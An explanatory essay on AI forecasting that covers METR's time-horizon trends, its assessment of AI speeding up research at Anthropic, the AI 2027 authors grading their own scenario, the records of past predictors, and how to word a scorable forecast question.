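Part of that gap arises because METR times a skilled person who is new to the task, while an employee who knows the code may be up to ten times as fast. Dividing by ten still leaves a gap of three to four times. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend predicts. The slower growth is the more serious objection because it would make a forecast increasingly wrong, whereas a constant gap would only push the predicted dates back.

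### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Extending a trend assumes that whatever drives it stays the same. If AI begins to do much of the research that improves AI, progress may be faster than the old rate.

In November 2026, METR published the findings of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company's internal version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused this, and they attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI. Employees using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, but people judge their own productivity poorly.

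The gain has other explanations. Naam points out that much of it was Anthropic catching up with its competitors, and he cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the gain.

Outsiders can't weigh these explanations properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

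### AI 2027, graded by its authors

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a dated scenario, a story that assigns dates to events. In it, a fictional company has an AI that programs better than any human by March 2027, one that does research better than any human around the end of that summer, and superintelligence by the end of the year. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that he and his co-authors knew of no good scenario that tried to play events all the way through.

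Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that by April 2025, lead author Kokotajlo's median for the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, had already moved to 2028. The median is the date by which he thought it more likely than not to happen. He still considered 2027 the single most likely year, or mode. The median can be later than the mode because the remaining probability stretches far into the future. A scenario has to follow one path, and readers can easily mistake that path for the forecast.

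Early in 2026, the authors graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They found that progress on the quantities they could measure had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later changed to "more like 75%". At 65% of the predicted pace from April 2025 onward, the superhuman programmer that the scenario predicts for March 2027 would arrive in about March 2028. At 75%, it would arrive in about November 2027.

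They deserve credit for publishing an unflattering number, but they were grading their own work and had to decide which predictions to count and how to average them.

Their forecasts have moved in both directions since then:

| Forecast made | What the forecasters expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion most likely in 2027 (Kokotajlo's median: 2028) |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding 3–5 years later than in their *AI 2027* model |
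| April 2026 | Full automation of coding in mid-2028, instead of late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher with 50% probability before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 |

The December figure comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which assumed less help from AI in the years before full automation. The rows cover different milestones, so they don't form a single series.

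METR's report on Anthropic was the main reason for the last change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from it that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be, which puts the world five months ahead of *AI 2027* on that measure. In August, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance under even their most aggressive model. They could check that forecast against the new estimate only because they had published the probabilities.

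They then tried several ways to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, which they define roughly as AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best researchers working without AI. Their estimates range from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several rely on the same report or on other figures from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If METR has overestimated AI's contribution, many of the dates will be too early.

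In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi accepts the general direction of *AI 2027* but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam, by contrast, calculates that the original scenario overestimates the length of real tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100. A detailed scenario can be ahead on one measure and far behind on another, so no one can say whether *AI 2027* was right without first listing the measures.

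### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*, a study of past predictions of human-level AI. Of the 257 predictions they studied, 95 gave a usable date. More than a third of these dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of when it was made. Experts and non-experts gave similar dates, and many of the dates had already passed.

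That study concerns one event, while other reviews cover futurists who made many predictions. Their results depend a good deal on who scores the predictions. Ray Kurzweil graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and found 86% correct or essentially correct. Armstrong split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and gave them to volunteers, who rated roughly half true or mostly true. When volunteers scored 105 of Kurzweil's statements about 2019, they rated more than half false.

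Arb Research, a consultancy, scored several hundred predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Of the predictions it could judge, a little under half of Asimov's and Clarke's came true, and about a third of Heinlein's did. The percentages reflect the writers' relative skill only if their predictions were equally difficult, because a writer can score well by making easy predictions, such as that people will still use roads.

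Recent panels have tended to underestimate AI progress on benchmarks. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, had professional forecasters predict how well AI would do on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. They predicted 12.7%, but the best model scored 50.3%. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

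Not all forecasts of AI underestimate its progress. Musk and Ford were too optimistic about driverless cars, which have to work in traffic and make money. Benchmark scores improve faster than other parts of AI, and companies train for them. A forecaster's record on benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of how well she will predict robots or jobs.

### Rewriting "Level 4 AI by 2028"

"Level 4" could mean an innovator on OpenAI's ladder, performance at the 99th percentile on Google DeepMind's, or a taxi without a driver. "By 2028" could mean before the year starts or before it ends. Suppose the speaker means OpenAI's Level 4 and the end of the year. A question that outsiders could score might read:

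> Before 1 January 2029, will one AI system solve at least 10 of 50 open problems in chemistry, biology and engineering? Fifteen named specialists will publish the problems by 30 June 2027. The system gets 30 days and a budget of $1 million. People may run the experiments it specifies but may not suggest ideas. A solution counts if two of three judges, who don't know whether a person or a machine produced it, find it correct and new. If nobody runs the test, the question is void.

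Each clause prevents a dispute that people would otherwise have in 2029. The budget excludes a system that succeeds by trying everything, and the rule about ideas distinguishes an innovator from a good assistant. The last sentence avoids the problem with *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a "no" might only mean that nobody tried.

Some of the choices are arbitrary. The threshold of ten problems out of 50 is a guess at what deserves the name "innovator", and 15 other specialists would choose easier or harder problems. The choice of fields matters even more, because after OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, a version about mathematics would be far more likely to resolve as "yes".

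The Brier score from a single question is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so it would help to also ask the same people about easier versions, such as five problems by the end of 2027.

The older methods differ most in how soon such checks are possible. A trend forecast can be tested within months, when a new model is released, provided the benchmark still has tasks hard enough for that model. A scenario can be proved wrong month by month, but only if it specifies which details count. Metaculus regularly resolves its shorter-term questions, but it has not yet scored forecasters on either of its AGI questions. Surveys take the longest to check, since a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 would be compatible with its arrival in 2030 or in 2070. Their shorter-term questions can reveal a mistake much sooner, as the ones about essays did.

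A forecast with clear criteria can still be inaccurate. Steinhardt's forecasters had a fixed set of problems, a deadline and a numerical score, and they missed by almost 38 percentage points. Because the question was exact, everyone could see the size of the error a year later.
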